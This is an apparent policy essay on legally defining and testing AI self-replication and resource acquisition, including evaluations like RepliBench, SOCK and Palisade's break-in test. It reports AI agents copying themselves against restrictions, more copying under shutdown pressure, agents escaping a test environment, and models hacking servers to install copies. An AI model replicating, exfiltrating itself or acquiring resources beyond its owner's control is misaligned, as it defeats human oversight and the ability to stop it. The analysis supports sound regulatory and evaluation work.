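The loose draft reaches the right result in the three cases that matter, but only because it covers everything. In the scaling case, a company could argue that its control program does the copying, not the model. That defence works until the company lets an agent manage its servers and decide when to start more. It also fails for agents that start helper agents for parts of a job.

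The tight draft does not cover ordinary business, but it is easy to escape. It misses a copy whose weights have been compressed, and an agent might compress them routinely just to fit the model onto a smaller machine. It also misses the copy in the free hosting account, even though the owner does not know it exists.

### A definition in five elements

A better definition would look at who can stop the copy. The first four elements below define replication, and the fifth defines resource acquisition.

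1. **An agent sets up another agent.** This excludes copying by a person or by a scaling program that follows fixed rules. How much help a person may give needs a clause of its own.
2. **The new agent runs on the same weights or weights derived from them, or it carries over the first agent's instructions and memory.** This excludes an unrelated chatbot that an agent installs for a customer.
3. **The new agent responds and can act, wherever its model runs.** This excludes backups, stored weights and unfinished installations. It includes copies that cannot copy again, and copies spread over several machines.
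4. **The new agent runs on a machine whose owner has not agreed to host it, or the person responsible for the first agent cannot stop it with access they already have.** This excludes automatic scaling, Alice's copy, and an agent that starts one server too many in its firm's own cloud account.
5. **An agent acquires resources when it gains the use of money, computing power or accounts without the honest agreement of both their holder and its own owner, or when it alone controls what it earns.** This excludes budgets, servers that the owner has paid for, and earnings that go to the owner.

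A law that required all five elements would not cover the Automaton agents if their creator paid for everything, so replication alone should trigger the basic duties. Unauthorised acquisition of resources could then trigger further duties.

The fourth element describes where the copy runs and who can reach it, conditions that testers can reproduce in a laboratory. It also avoids the problem with approval in the Beijing wording.

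The second element causes more trouble in a capability trigger. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes the technical steps of scaffold copying as trivial for current models, and some hosting is free. If the ability to copy instructions and memory were enough, the trigger would probably cover nearly every leading model on sale, and duties to guard the weights would not address that copying. A capability trigger should therefore use only the part of the element about weights. An event trigger should use both parts, because a scaffold copy that is already running out of its owner's reach needs to be stopped whichever model it calls.

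## Deciding how much human help is allowed

Every AI agent depends on people, including those who run power stations, make chips, repair network cables and rent out servers. If a law applies only to agents that can keep going "without human support", a developer can argue that no such agent exists. A regulator could make the opposite mistake by treating even an engineer who restarts the agent every morning as an ordinary supplier. The law therefore has to say whose help counts as human support.

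### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

The word "autonomous" covers two properties. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a 2013 article on military and space robots by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, calls them self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have one without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers, for example, could do more on their own than NASA allowed. A failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely.

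OpenAI's agents acted without human approval when they got out of an internal test environment and into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. *On the Loose*, Hyperdimensional's essay on the incident, notes that the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines and that the agents did not try to copy them or find other computing power. Although the agents were directing themselves, OpenAI could have stopped them by turning off its own hardware.

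A phrase like "without human support" describes self-sufficiency. The definition of replication proposed above also covers whether the responsible person can stop a copy, which concerns self-directedness. A statute should test the two separately, because an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers but stops when its owner tells it to is an ordinary commercial product.

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that nothing is self-sufficient in every situation. A Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but relies on a team, and the team relies on the rest of the Navy. A law triggered only by complete independence from other people would therefore never apply.

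### Whether a hired person counts as help

Published definitions differ on whether an agent can recruit people to help it and still count as autonomous. PromptRiskDB's *Autonomous replication and adaptation capability*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks, includes the capacity to earn money and so "independently acquire any necessary human assistance". The Beijing red line concerns systems that can copy themselves without human approval and assistance. An agent that pays a stranger to set up a server has the ability described in the catalogue entry, but its developer could argue that it falls outside the Beijing line because a human assisted.

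The stricter wording is easier to apply, since a court only has to find a person who did one of the steps. It also excludes agents that can do little by themselves. But a dangerous agent would then fall outside the law if it paid someone $20 to do one step, which is hard to defend. Hiring someone does not show that an agent cannot support itself, any more than it does for a company.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a better starting point. It describes a "self-sovereign" agent as one that gets enough resources to keep operating "without a fixed human sponsor". The word "fixed" matters because it distinguishes dependence on a particular person from dependence on people in general.

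### The substitution test

A drafter can turn that idea into a two-part test for each helper. The person's help should count as human support only if the agent would stop without it and could not find a replacement in time by its own efforts.

Taken literally, this test gives the wrong result for the electricity grid, because an agent would stop without it and could not build another. The law needs an exception for the general availability of power, networks and computing services, but it should not cover a particular cloud company's willingness to keep a customer.

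An unwitting contractor is usually easy to replace. Qu and colleagues mention RentAHuman, a site where agents can hire people for physical tasks. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of design fiction, describes an agent that divides a scheme among hired workers so that none understands the whole. If one worker quits, the agent posts the errand again, so the worker's help does not count as support.

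A paid helper who knows what is going on may be harder to replace, because fewer people would take the job. That knowledge affects the helper's own guilt, but the agent's persistence still depends on whether it could find someone else. The agent probably could not replace a helper who alone holds the password to its only server.

Some people may help agents without being paid. Hyperdimensional gives a first-hand account of people, some of them well resourced, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they are convinced that software can never be unsafe. A sympathiser who hosts an agent on a home computer is human support if the agent has nowhere else to run. A court could then stop the agent by ordering the sympathiser to switch the computer off, provided that investigators can locate it.

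An owner who launches an agent and leaves has already withdrawn. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* imagines an engineer who gives a coding agent $50 and walks away while it bids for freelance jobs. The launch should not count as continuing support, but the $50 does until the agent has spent it, so nobody can apply the test before then. Owners may also withdraw without meaning to. Hu and Fangting describe agents that keep trading after the owner has died or lost the keys.

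Testers can withdraw a hint by running the test again without it. They then don't have to decide whether the idea came from them or the model, which may be impossible. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that human and machine contributions to a shared task can become too entangled for a court to separate. In the GPT-4 test, the researchers suggested hiring someone and supplied the TaskRabbit account. The suggestion should not rule out a finding that the model had the ability, because a malicious customer could type the same words. The account is more serious help, and the testers would need to find out whether the model could get one itself.

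The test is more difficult when helpers act together or when the agent has a reserve:

| Case | If the helper withdrew | Human support? |
|---|---|---|
| A sympathiser hosts the only running copy, which has plenty of money | The agent stops before it can spend any | Yes |
| The same agent has a second copy on a rented server | The second copy continues and rents another server | No |
| Ten volunteers host copies and follow one organiser's instructions | All ten copies stop when the organiser says so | Yes, because the group acts as one helper |
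| An agent calls one company's model but has an account with another | It switches, if the second model is good enough | No |
| An owner pays bills that the agent could pay from its earnings | The agent pays them | No, although the owner may still control it |
| An agent invents a human owner to satisfy a registration rule | There is nobody to withdraw | No |

The first two cases differ because a host can shut down a server without warning. Qu and colleagues describe the same weakness in an agent that funds itself but runs in one place, since its money is useless once the machine is off. An agent that loses a customer or a donor has more time. If it costs $1,000 a month to run and has $500 left, it can look for new income for about 15 days. Lawmakers should assume that everyone except hosts gives ordinary notice and that hosts give none, because a real shutdown order would come without warning.

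One objection is that this test requires a court to guess what would have happened without the helper. Testers in a laboratory can find out by removing the helper. They should do so, because Bradshaw and colleagues warn that replacing one participant often changes the work of all the others. For an agent already at large, the best evidence is its history. A court does not have to guess if the agent has already lost one host and found another.

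A harder objection is that the result depends on the market as well as the model. A model could fail the test this year and pass next year, without any change to it, because more companies had started selling servers to anonymous customers. The new result would be correct, because the danger would have grown, but a developer needs to know whether its model triggers the law. A regulator could publish a list of the services that testers should assume are available, and update it on fixed dates.

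### Agents built to pay their own way

Several agents released since 2024 were meant to support themselves, usually with cryptocurrency. The best known is Truth Terminal, the researcher Andy Ayrey's chatbot, which has posted on X since mid-2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin after they discussed its goals and needs, according to IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight*. By October 2024 its wallet held nearly half a million dollars, which the Daily Dot attributed to donations from traders of memecoins, tokens that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble.

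Truth Terminal would still fail the test because it relied on people. Arkham (2024) reported that people set up its wallet, and Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* objects that people had to paste its replies into X and manage its logins. Without them, the agent would have stopped posting and probably could not have spent its fortune.

Nous Research, an AI company, described tee_hee_he, an agent without that dependence. It held its X password and wallet key inside secure hardware that hid them even from the developers. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) notes that the design included a timed recovery window and that no developer could act as the agent during the run.

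A wallet lets an agent trade without asking for approval, but its operators may still be able to shut down the servers it needs, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) holds that owning its keys on tamper-resistant systems can make an agent self-sovereign. That claim is too strong if "self-sovereign" means that nobody can stop the agent.

Spore.fun, which a team at the computing network Phala launched in December 2024, came closer to the legal idea of replication. Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months in *Spore in the Wild*. Each agent issued its own memecoin and used the proceeds to rent secure computing from Phala. An agent could produce offspring if its coin reached a total value of $500,000, but had to destroy itself if the coin did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days.

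The agents produced 13 offspring: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all 13 were gone, and only the original agent remained, with $114,072 in its wallet. If it could spend all of that, it could rent a single A100 chip for nearly seven years at $1,400 a month.

People were more involved than the project's motto, "AI must be created only by AI", suggests. Traders with automated tools bought up new agents' coins as soon as they went on sale, and the launch procedure needed two rounds of patches to cope. Holders of a parent agent's coin also voted on the character of its offspring, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). The agents could probably have replicated without the voters, but not without Phala unless they could have moved to another network, and Hu and Rong report no such move. The copying was also a fixed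 routine that ran when the coin's price reached the target, so it might not count as one agent setting up another.

Automaton, Sigil Wen's project to release self-replicating agents, has a similar weakness. Wen advertises it with the line "No human operator required" and says an agent that cannot pay ceases to exist. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reported in February that thousands of agents were running and that agents were using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes, which shows that they spend money but not that they earn it. The agents rely on Wen's company, Conway, for their accounts, their servers and the messages they send each other, and OKX notes that Conway's software is closed-source. Wen buys the physical servers himself. If he turned them off, an agent could continue only if it had already arranged to run elsewhere.

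These agents got their money mainly from gifts and speculation. There is less evidence about agents that fund themselves by selling work. Qu and colleagues cite one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At that pace it would make roughly $870 a month, enough to rent an A100 at the cheapest rates if it had no other costs.

They also cite a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. That figure dates from October 2025, so it is a poor guide to current agents. The index also does not measure whether an agent can find clients, keep its accounts open or make a profit.

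Hyperdimensional calls the cost of computing the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply. The more immediate limit on the agents described here was that each relied on one operator or host, so a regulator who looked only at their bank balances would have overestimated their independence.

### How long persistence must last

A test for persistence needs a minimum period, or an agent that ran for an hour on donated money would qualify. Qu and colleagues use a break-even condition, under which expected revenue must cover the costs of the model, tools, servers, transactions and failed attempts over a chosen period. The choice of period can decide the result, because a memecoin agent might break even during the week its coin is popular but not afterwards.

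For an agent that pays its own costs, a sensible minimum is to keep running for one full billing cycle, usually a month, after its starting money runs out. It should also have to survive losing at least one host during that time. Without the first condition, an agent given enough starting money could pass without earning anything.

The same one-month minimum would be too long for an agent that steals computing power, because it has no bills to pay. Guan and colleagues ended each run of their worm after seven days, so no run could have counted as persistent under that rule. For such agents, it makes more sense to base the minimum on how long victims take to notice. Ten days would be reasonable, since Air and colleagues cite that as the typical detection time.

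Simulating the bills and shutdowns on a faster clock would save testers time, but it could make an agent look more durable than it is. Small errors build up over long runs, as Qu and colleagues point out, and they have less time to build up when a month is compressed into two days.

The 30-day minimum should apply only to a capability trigger, because the authorities have no reason to wait before acting if a copy is already running on a stranger's server.

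Some agents may also stop and restart. Hu and Fangting describe an agent that freezes when its wallet is empty and restarts when anyone adds money, even decades later. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Frozen time should not count towards the minimum, since the agent does nothing, but a freeze should not reset the count either. Otherwise an agent that repeatedly ran for 29 days and paused for one would never qualify.

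## Testing whether a model can replicate

A regulator needs a test to determine which models meet the definition in a capability trigger. Testers have used two designs. A component test gives a model one precursor task at a time, such as renting a server or installing software, and scores each separately. An end-to-end test gives the model the whole replication task and checks at the end whether a working copy is running.

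A component test is easier to run safely, since the testers can imitate a bank or a cloud provider instead of using a real one. It also shows which step a model fails at. But the testers prepare a clean starting point for every task, so the model never has to deal with its mistakes from earlier tasks, as it would in an end-to-end test. One success in an end-to-end test proves that the model can do the whole job under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be good at every step except one.

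### One step at a time

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models going back to early 2023 on the separate skills that replication requires. Its benchmark, RepliBench, contains 20 tasks, including passing a know-your-customer check and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The Institute compared models over time on 11 of the 20 tasks, with ten attempts at each. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

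The 60% is an average across separate tasks, with better results for getting money and computing power than for the later steps, so it is not the chance that a model would replicate. Even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate unprompted, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Institute sensibly keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, but outsiders therefore cannot judge how closely each simplified task resembles its real-world version.

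The way testers count attempts also affects the score. Air and colleagues cite a RepliBench result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would score above 50%. Counting the best of ten makes sense for a step that an agent can retry unnoticed, such as installing software. It overstates a model's ability to pass an identity check if one failure closes the account.

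In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o on component tasks. One task was to load an open-source model through a cloud account that the testers supplied. Some easier versions gave hints or covered only part of a task. The model scored zero, but OpenAI reported that it completed some of the substeps. A regulator who saw only the score would not have known that the model could already do parts of the job.

The tasks in *SOCK*, a benchmark by Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), are much easier. *SOCK* gave eight models a command line inside containers, which are isolated compartments that behave like separate small computers. Each model had to copy its agent's code into a folder, start a new process, leave a process running in the background, schedule a program to restart at intervals, and copy its code into a neighbouring container. The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and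 task.

None of these tasks requires a model to move its weights or leave a working agent on another machine. The last task ends when the code arrives. A model could therefore pass all five without meeting the definition of replication proposed earlier. Each pair also seems to have been run only once, so some of the 26 passes may have been luck.

*SOCK* also ranks models by an "R-score", which is even less suitable for a law. The score for each task is the product of ratings for success, depth of replication, speed, stealth and quality of reasoning, divided by one plus the share of each resource budget that the model used. Using ten times the memory budget therefore divides the task's score by at least 11. The final figure is the geometric mean of the five task scores, so one very low score can greatly reduce it. Four tasks at 50 and one at 1 would average about 23.

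Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but got the lowest R-score, 7.58, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for the highest, 52.76. A legal threshold based on this score would treat a model that replicates slowly and expensively as safer than one that usually fails.

### On a machine that the testers provide

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran an end-to-end test with most obstacles removed in their second study of the subject, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They tested 32 open-weight models ten times each. They told each agent to replicate itself into a second container and gave it the login details it needed to get one. The agent already had its own weights and start-up scripts. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to notice what was missing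 and install it.

Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes. A trial succeeded if the model and its scaffold were both running in the second container and answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The two best, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded in seven trials out of ten. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three. Some trials also succeeded when the second container had incomplete software, restricted network access or too little disk space.

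Ten trials are enough to show that a model can do the task, but too few to measure how reliably it does so. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 40% to 89%, at the 95% confidence level. The study's main weakness is that the agents did not have to find a machine, pay for it or break into it. The study also left out closed models, whose weights the agents could not have copied.

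The Fudan team argues that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported little success with stronger models because their tests did not elicit the models' full abilities. The team's scaffold made a model list what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead before each action. Poor elicitation is a plausible explanation, but the tasks also differed. OpenAI's involved a Bitcoin wallet and Google DeepMind's a real cloud platform, while the Fudan agents logged in to a local imitation of a cloud platform. Separating the two explanations would require running the different scaffolds on the same task.

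The evidence that scaffolds matter in general is better. On a benchmark of software engineering problems in late 2024, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. The gap has since shown signs of closing. A tester who tries only one simple scaffold may still get a score well below what a determined user could achieve, and the Institute acknowledges that its results may generally be underestimates.

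### Copying as part of ordinary work

An agent may also copy itself because copying helps with an assigned job. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) by putting 21 models in charge of a service running on Kubernetes, a program that manages copies of a service across several machines. The instructions did not mention replication. In the first job, the agent had to bring an overloaded service back to normal. In the second, it had to keep the service available while an outside process kept removing copies. Each model had command-line access to the cluster of machines and ten trials at each job.

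The researchers counted how often an agent made more copies than it needed. In the first job, Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both added copies in every trial. The Qwen model made too many every time, 66 in all, while Claude made 20 and never exceeded what the job required. In the second job, Claude made too many copies in 90% of trials and the Qwen model never did. A single rating of how freely each model copies itself would have been wrong for one of the two jobs.

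In a variation on the first job, the researchers forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then added copies in two of ten trials, down from nine. Qwen3-32b, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, went only from ten to nine. The paper's table shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied perfectly but Claude Sonnet 4 still added copies in all ten trials, although Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly.

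The researchers then told the agents that failure would lead to shutdown, and the number of o4-mini trials with copying rose from two to three out of ten. They take this as a sign that pressure to survive can override a restriction. One extra trial is far too little evidence for that, though the number of trials in which o4-mini made too many copies also rose, from none to two.

For a capability trigger, the study's main weakness is its definition of replication. The agent gives one command, and Kubernetes starts another copy of the service on machines the owner has provided. This is very close to automatic scaling, which a legal definition should exclude. The closed models ran on their companies' servers throughout, so their weights never moved. The study is more useful for measuring propensity and whether a model respects a limit that gets in the way of its work.

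### Breaking into the machine first

Palisade's May 2026 test is the most demanding of these, because the agent had to gain control of another machine before copying anything to it. Air and colleagues gave each agent basic software tools and a prompt that named the target, a server with one deliberate weakness, and told the agent to break in and install a copy. The agents then worked without human help.

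Claude Opus 4.6 left a working copy in 81% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%. In both cases the copy was of another model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, because the weights of Claude and GPT stay on their companies' servers. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights and also succeeded in 33% of runs. The researchers recorded how far each run got:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control of the target | Copied the weights | Left a working copy |
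|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

The results in the table are a good reason to run both component and end-to-end tests. All three Claude models broke into the target almost every time, so a test of hacking alone would have shown no progress over nine months. Most of the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 came in getting the installed model to answer once its weights had been copied. Opus 4.5 did this for 6 of the 32 sets of weights it copied, and Opus 4.6 for 29 of 35. An end-to-end score without the intermediate steps would not have shown where that improvement came from.

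Claude's 81% success rate applies only to the first copy, because Claude installs a different model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. That model succeeds much less often, so a chain that Claude started would continue at the weaker model's rate. When Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's copies attacked a second target and then a third, they succeeded in 9% and 6% of runs, respectively. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of four rented machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single prompt. This shows that such a chain is possible, but a single demonstration isn't enough to estimate how often one would succeed.

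The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. Over all runs, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% and Qwen3.6-27B in 27%. Excluding refusals is right for a capability trigger, because a model that refuses one wording of a task may accept another, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The rate over all runs is still useful for a closed model, because its users cannot retrain it as freely.

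Outside experts thought the headline result sounded more alarming than the experiment was. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the researchers told the models to replicate, gave them the tools and pointed them at systems made vulnerable on purpose. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described the work as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks.

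The objection about weak targets is correct, and Air and colleagues concede most of it. The targets had no firewall for web traffic and no system for detecting intruders, stored login details where real applications rarely keep them, and already had suitable GPUs installed. A rate of 81% against such machines is very weak evidence of the rate against a well-run company.

The same experiment probably understates what the models could do once they were inside. The researchers did not train any model for the task or adapt the scaffold to particular open-weight models. When a run failed after the agent had handed the copying to a helper, usually the model had run out of working memory or the transfer had run out of time. The figures for installing a copy may therefore be too low, but that does not correct the figures for breaking in, which are too high for the real world.

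Watkins also told Live Science that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to replicate feasibly. The experts expected hundreds of gigabytes of traffic to look suspicious on a monitored network. These objections are strong for the largest models but weaker for a model that runs on one chip. Large transfers of model files are also routine at the organisations that own suitable GPUs.

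Another of the experts, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School, called the system "more a worm with a planner attached" than anything conscious. The rule does not depend on consciousness, so a drafter can agree with him and still want it.

### What the system cards of late 2026 cover

The newest closed models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from February and March 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. The obvious place to look for newer results is the system card, the safety document a company publishes with a model.

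OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) groups capability tests under three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Replication is not among them because OpenAI decided in 2025 to treat it as a research category. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two categories. A regulator therefore has ratings for several related abilities but not for replication.

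The cybersecurity rating is the most relevant. GPT-6 Astra is the first model to be rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), this means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model with that ability would presumably have little trouble with Palisade's targets, so the objection about weak defences applies less to it. But the rating does not measure whether the model could then install a copy of itself and keep it running.

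Anthropic considers autonomous replication as part of an overall judgement of risk. Its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists self-exfiltration and autonomous operation as one of six pathways to harm. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Such a judgement takes the company's monitoring and security into account. It may be the right basis for deciding whether to release a model, but it cannot replace a test result under a rule that depends only on what the model can do.

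The published percentages therefore mostly describe older models. GPT-4o's score of zero is from 2024, and the 60% on the UK benchmark is from summer 2025. *SOCK* and *Dive into the Agent Matrix* also tested models from 2025 or earlier. Success on Palisade's test rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart, so a statute should require a new test for each major model rather than let developers rely on the previous model's score.

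### Judging a test before relying on it

The studies differ most in how much of the job they left to the model:

| Test | Getting a machine | Getting the weights | Installing a working copy | Keeping it running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks |
| Raizada and colleagues | Provided | Not part of the test | Copying code only | Background process and scheduled restart |
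| Fudan University | Provided, with login details | Provided | Tested | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Provided | Closed models' weights never moved | One command to the cluster | Tested in the second job |
| Air and colleagues | Break-in to a weak, named target | Provided | Tested | Not tested |

None of the end-to-end tests required an agent to earn or spend money to get its machine, so the evidence about paying for computing power comes only from component tasks. They also did not check whether a copy could last a month and survive the loss of a host.

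A regulator who receives a test report, from a developer or anyone else, can check it against five questions.

1. **How realistic was it?** The report should list every step that the testers did for the model or made easier, including supplying the machine and leaving login details on it. If the agent had to break in, at least one target should have had ordinary defences. A simplified test can still be good evidence about the steps that the testers left alone.

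2. **How hard did the testers try to bring out the ability?** They should have used more than one scaffold and several wordings of the task, with enough time and working memory to finish it. For an open-weight model they should also have tried further training, since its users can do the same. The report should give the success rate with and without refusals.

3. **What hints did the model get?** Naming the target or providing a start-up script is more substantial help than telling the model to replicate. The report should give results with and without each important hint.

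4. **How many trials were there, and how did the testers count them?** Ten trials can show that something is possible. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100. The report should give the number of successes and attempts for each model and step, and make clear whether a pass means success on a typical attempt or on the best of several.

5. **Who ran the test, and who could change it?** A developer benefits from a low score, and a research group may get more attention for a high one. Palisade published its code and records of its runs, so others can check them. OpenAI had the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, carry out outside alignment evaluations of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic included a METR report on capabilities in its card for Mythos 5.2, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.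 An outside name is not enough by itself, though. The regulator should also ask who chose the tasks, whether the outside testers had the final model, and whether the developer could hold back their results.

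## Deciding whether partial success counts

A test report usually gives several success rates, but a capability trigger is either met or not. Suppose testers prepare the starting point for each stage, and a model obtains weights in 90% of attempts, gets computing power in 80%, installs a working copy in 60% and keeps it running in 50%. A drafter has at least five ways to turn these rates into a yes or no answer.

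### Five rules for combining the stages

A full-success rule applies only if testers have seen the model complete all four stages in one run, while an any-stage rule applies once the model is good at one of them. A weighted score adds up the success rates for the stages, giving each a set weight, and a weakest-stage rule uses only the lowest rate. The law could also apply when the model's estimated chance of completing all four stages is above a stated level. If success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the others, that chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.216.

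Two other invented models show how the rules differ:

| Rule | Model A: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | Model B: 1, 1, 1, 0 | Model C: 0.7 at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing a full success in ten runs | 91% | 0% | 94% |
| Any stage (the best rate) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Weighted score (equal weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weakest stage | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Estimated chance of the whole sequence | 0.216 | 0 | 0.240 |

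The any-stage rule and the weighted score both rank Model B highest, although it can never replicate by itself. Changing the weights does not solve this, because in any sum a high score at one stage can offset failure at another. The R-score that Raizada and colleagues use is also too lenient, because a failed task can earn up to half credit for partial progress. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a commentary on a 2024 model bill, raises a similar concern about officials granting a permit because an applicant ticked seven boxes out of ten.

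The weakest-stage rule avoids that mistake and doesn't assume that the stages are independent, since a model cannot pass all four stages more often than it passes the hardest one. But the rule treats a model that passes one stage 50% of the time and the other three every time the same as a model that passes each stage 50% of the time. The first model has a 50% chance of finishing all four stages, while the second has about a 6% chance if the stages are independent.

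Full success is the hardest finding to dispute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measures self-replication by how often an agent completes the whole sequence. If the law requires only one observed success, though, the result depends heavily on the number of runs. Model A has a 22% chance of triggering the rule in one run and a 91% chance in ten, so a developer that wants to avoid the duties will run the test once.

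The estimated chance is the best basis for a trigger because it is closest to the risk the law is meant to address, but it is also the easiest to get wrong.

### Retries, detection and help

An agent that fails can often try again. Model A fails 78.4% of the time, so its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries is 1 − 0.784^5, or about 70%. Its chance of succeeding in all five is only 0.05%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats the first measure as an optimistic bound on ability and the second as a pessimistic one. A developer could truthfully report either. A law about escape should specify the chance of at least one success, because one working copy is enough for an escape to succeed.

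Other changes in the assumptions matter as much:

| Assumption about Model A | Chance of a working copy that keeps running |
|---|---|
| One try | 22% |
| Five tries, each starting from the beginning | 70% |
| Five tries, but half of all failures lead someone to stop the agent | 35% |
| One try, with one repeat allowed at each stage | 60% |
| One try, with up to five attempts at each stage | 96% |
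| One try, with a person doing the hardest stage | 43% |

The gap between 70% and 96% comes entirely from how much progress a failure destroys, since both plans allow at most 20 attempts at a stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to a Google DeepMind test in which two Gemini models failed every attempt at four milestones. Under the paper's assumptions, those results support a 1% limit on the risk that an agent completes the task within 169 attempts if each failure sends it back to the start, but within only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

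Detection reduces the benefit of repeated tries. If half of all failures lead to discovery, even unlimited tries would raise Model A's chance of success only to 36%.

If a person helps Model B with the fourth stage, it goes from never replicating to always replicating. Under the substitution test for human help, a helper who could be replaced doesn't count as support, so testers should treat a stage as passed if the agent could hire someone to do it.

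The stages may not be independent either. If the same easy targets account for the successes at every stage, Model A's chance of passing them all in one try could be as high as 50%, the rate for its weakest stage. If no target allows success at every stage, the chance could be zero. A shared cause can also make retries useless. Suppose Model A gets through only when a cloud provider has a lax policy, and 21.6% of providers do. Five tries at one provider then have a 21.6% chance of at least one success, the same as a single try, compared with 70% for five tries at different providers.

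Multiplying stage rates can also give the wrong success rate because agents take routes that the testers did not foresee. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared the product of stage rates with the real success rate on ten tasks, mostly using GPT-4o. When only the final answer counted, the real rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on seven tasks, and the product was consistently too low. When the agent had to pass every milestone in order, the real rate fell outside the interval on only one task. A regulator should therefore treat a product of stage rates as provisional and ask for some complete runs.

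### When copies outnumber losses

One escaped copy may do little if someone finds it before it makes another. Whether copies spread depends on the reproduction number, the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone stops it. The critical value is one, at which each copy on average only replaces itself. At 0.8, a hundred copies make 80, those make 64, and copying ends after about 500 copies in all. At 1.2, a hundred copies make 120, then 144, and the twentieth generation has about 3,800.

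These are averages, and luck matters while there are few copies. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) gives the classical result that a line of copies is certain to die out eventually if the average is one or less, and has some chance of surviving if it is higher. In the paper's simulations with an average of three, populations that took off reached 100,000 agents in a median of 11 generations. At an hour per generation, that would take 11 hours, though suitable machines might run out first.

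A model with a low success rate can still produce more than one new copy per existing copy on average. Model A succeeds 21.6% of the time, so a copy that makes five tries before someone stops it produces an average of 1.08 new copies. If every copy makes five tries, a line that starts from one copy has about an 18% chance of continuing indefinitely. With ten copies at the start, the chance that at least one line continues is about 86%.

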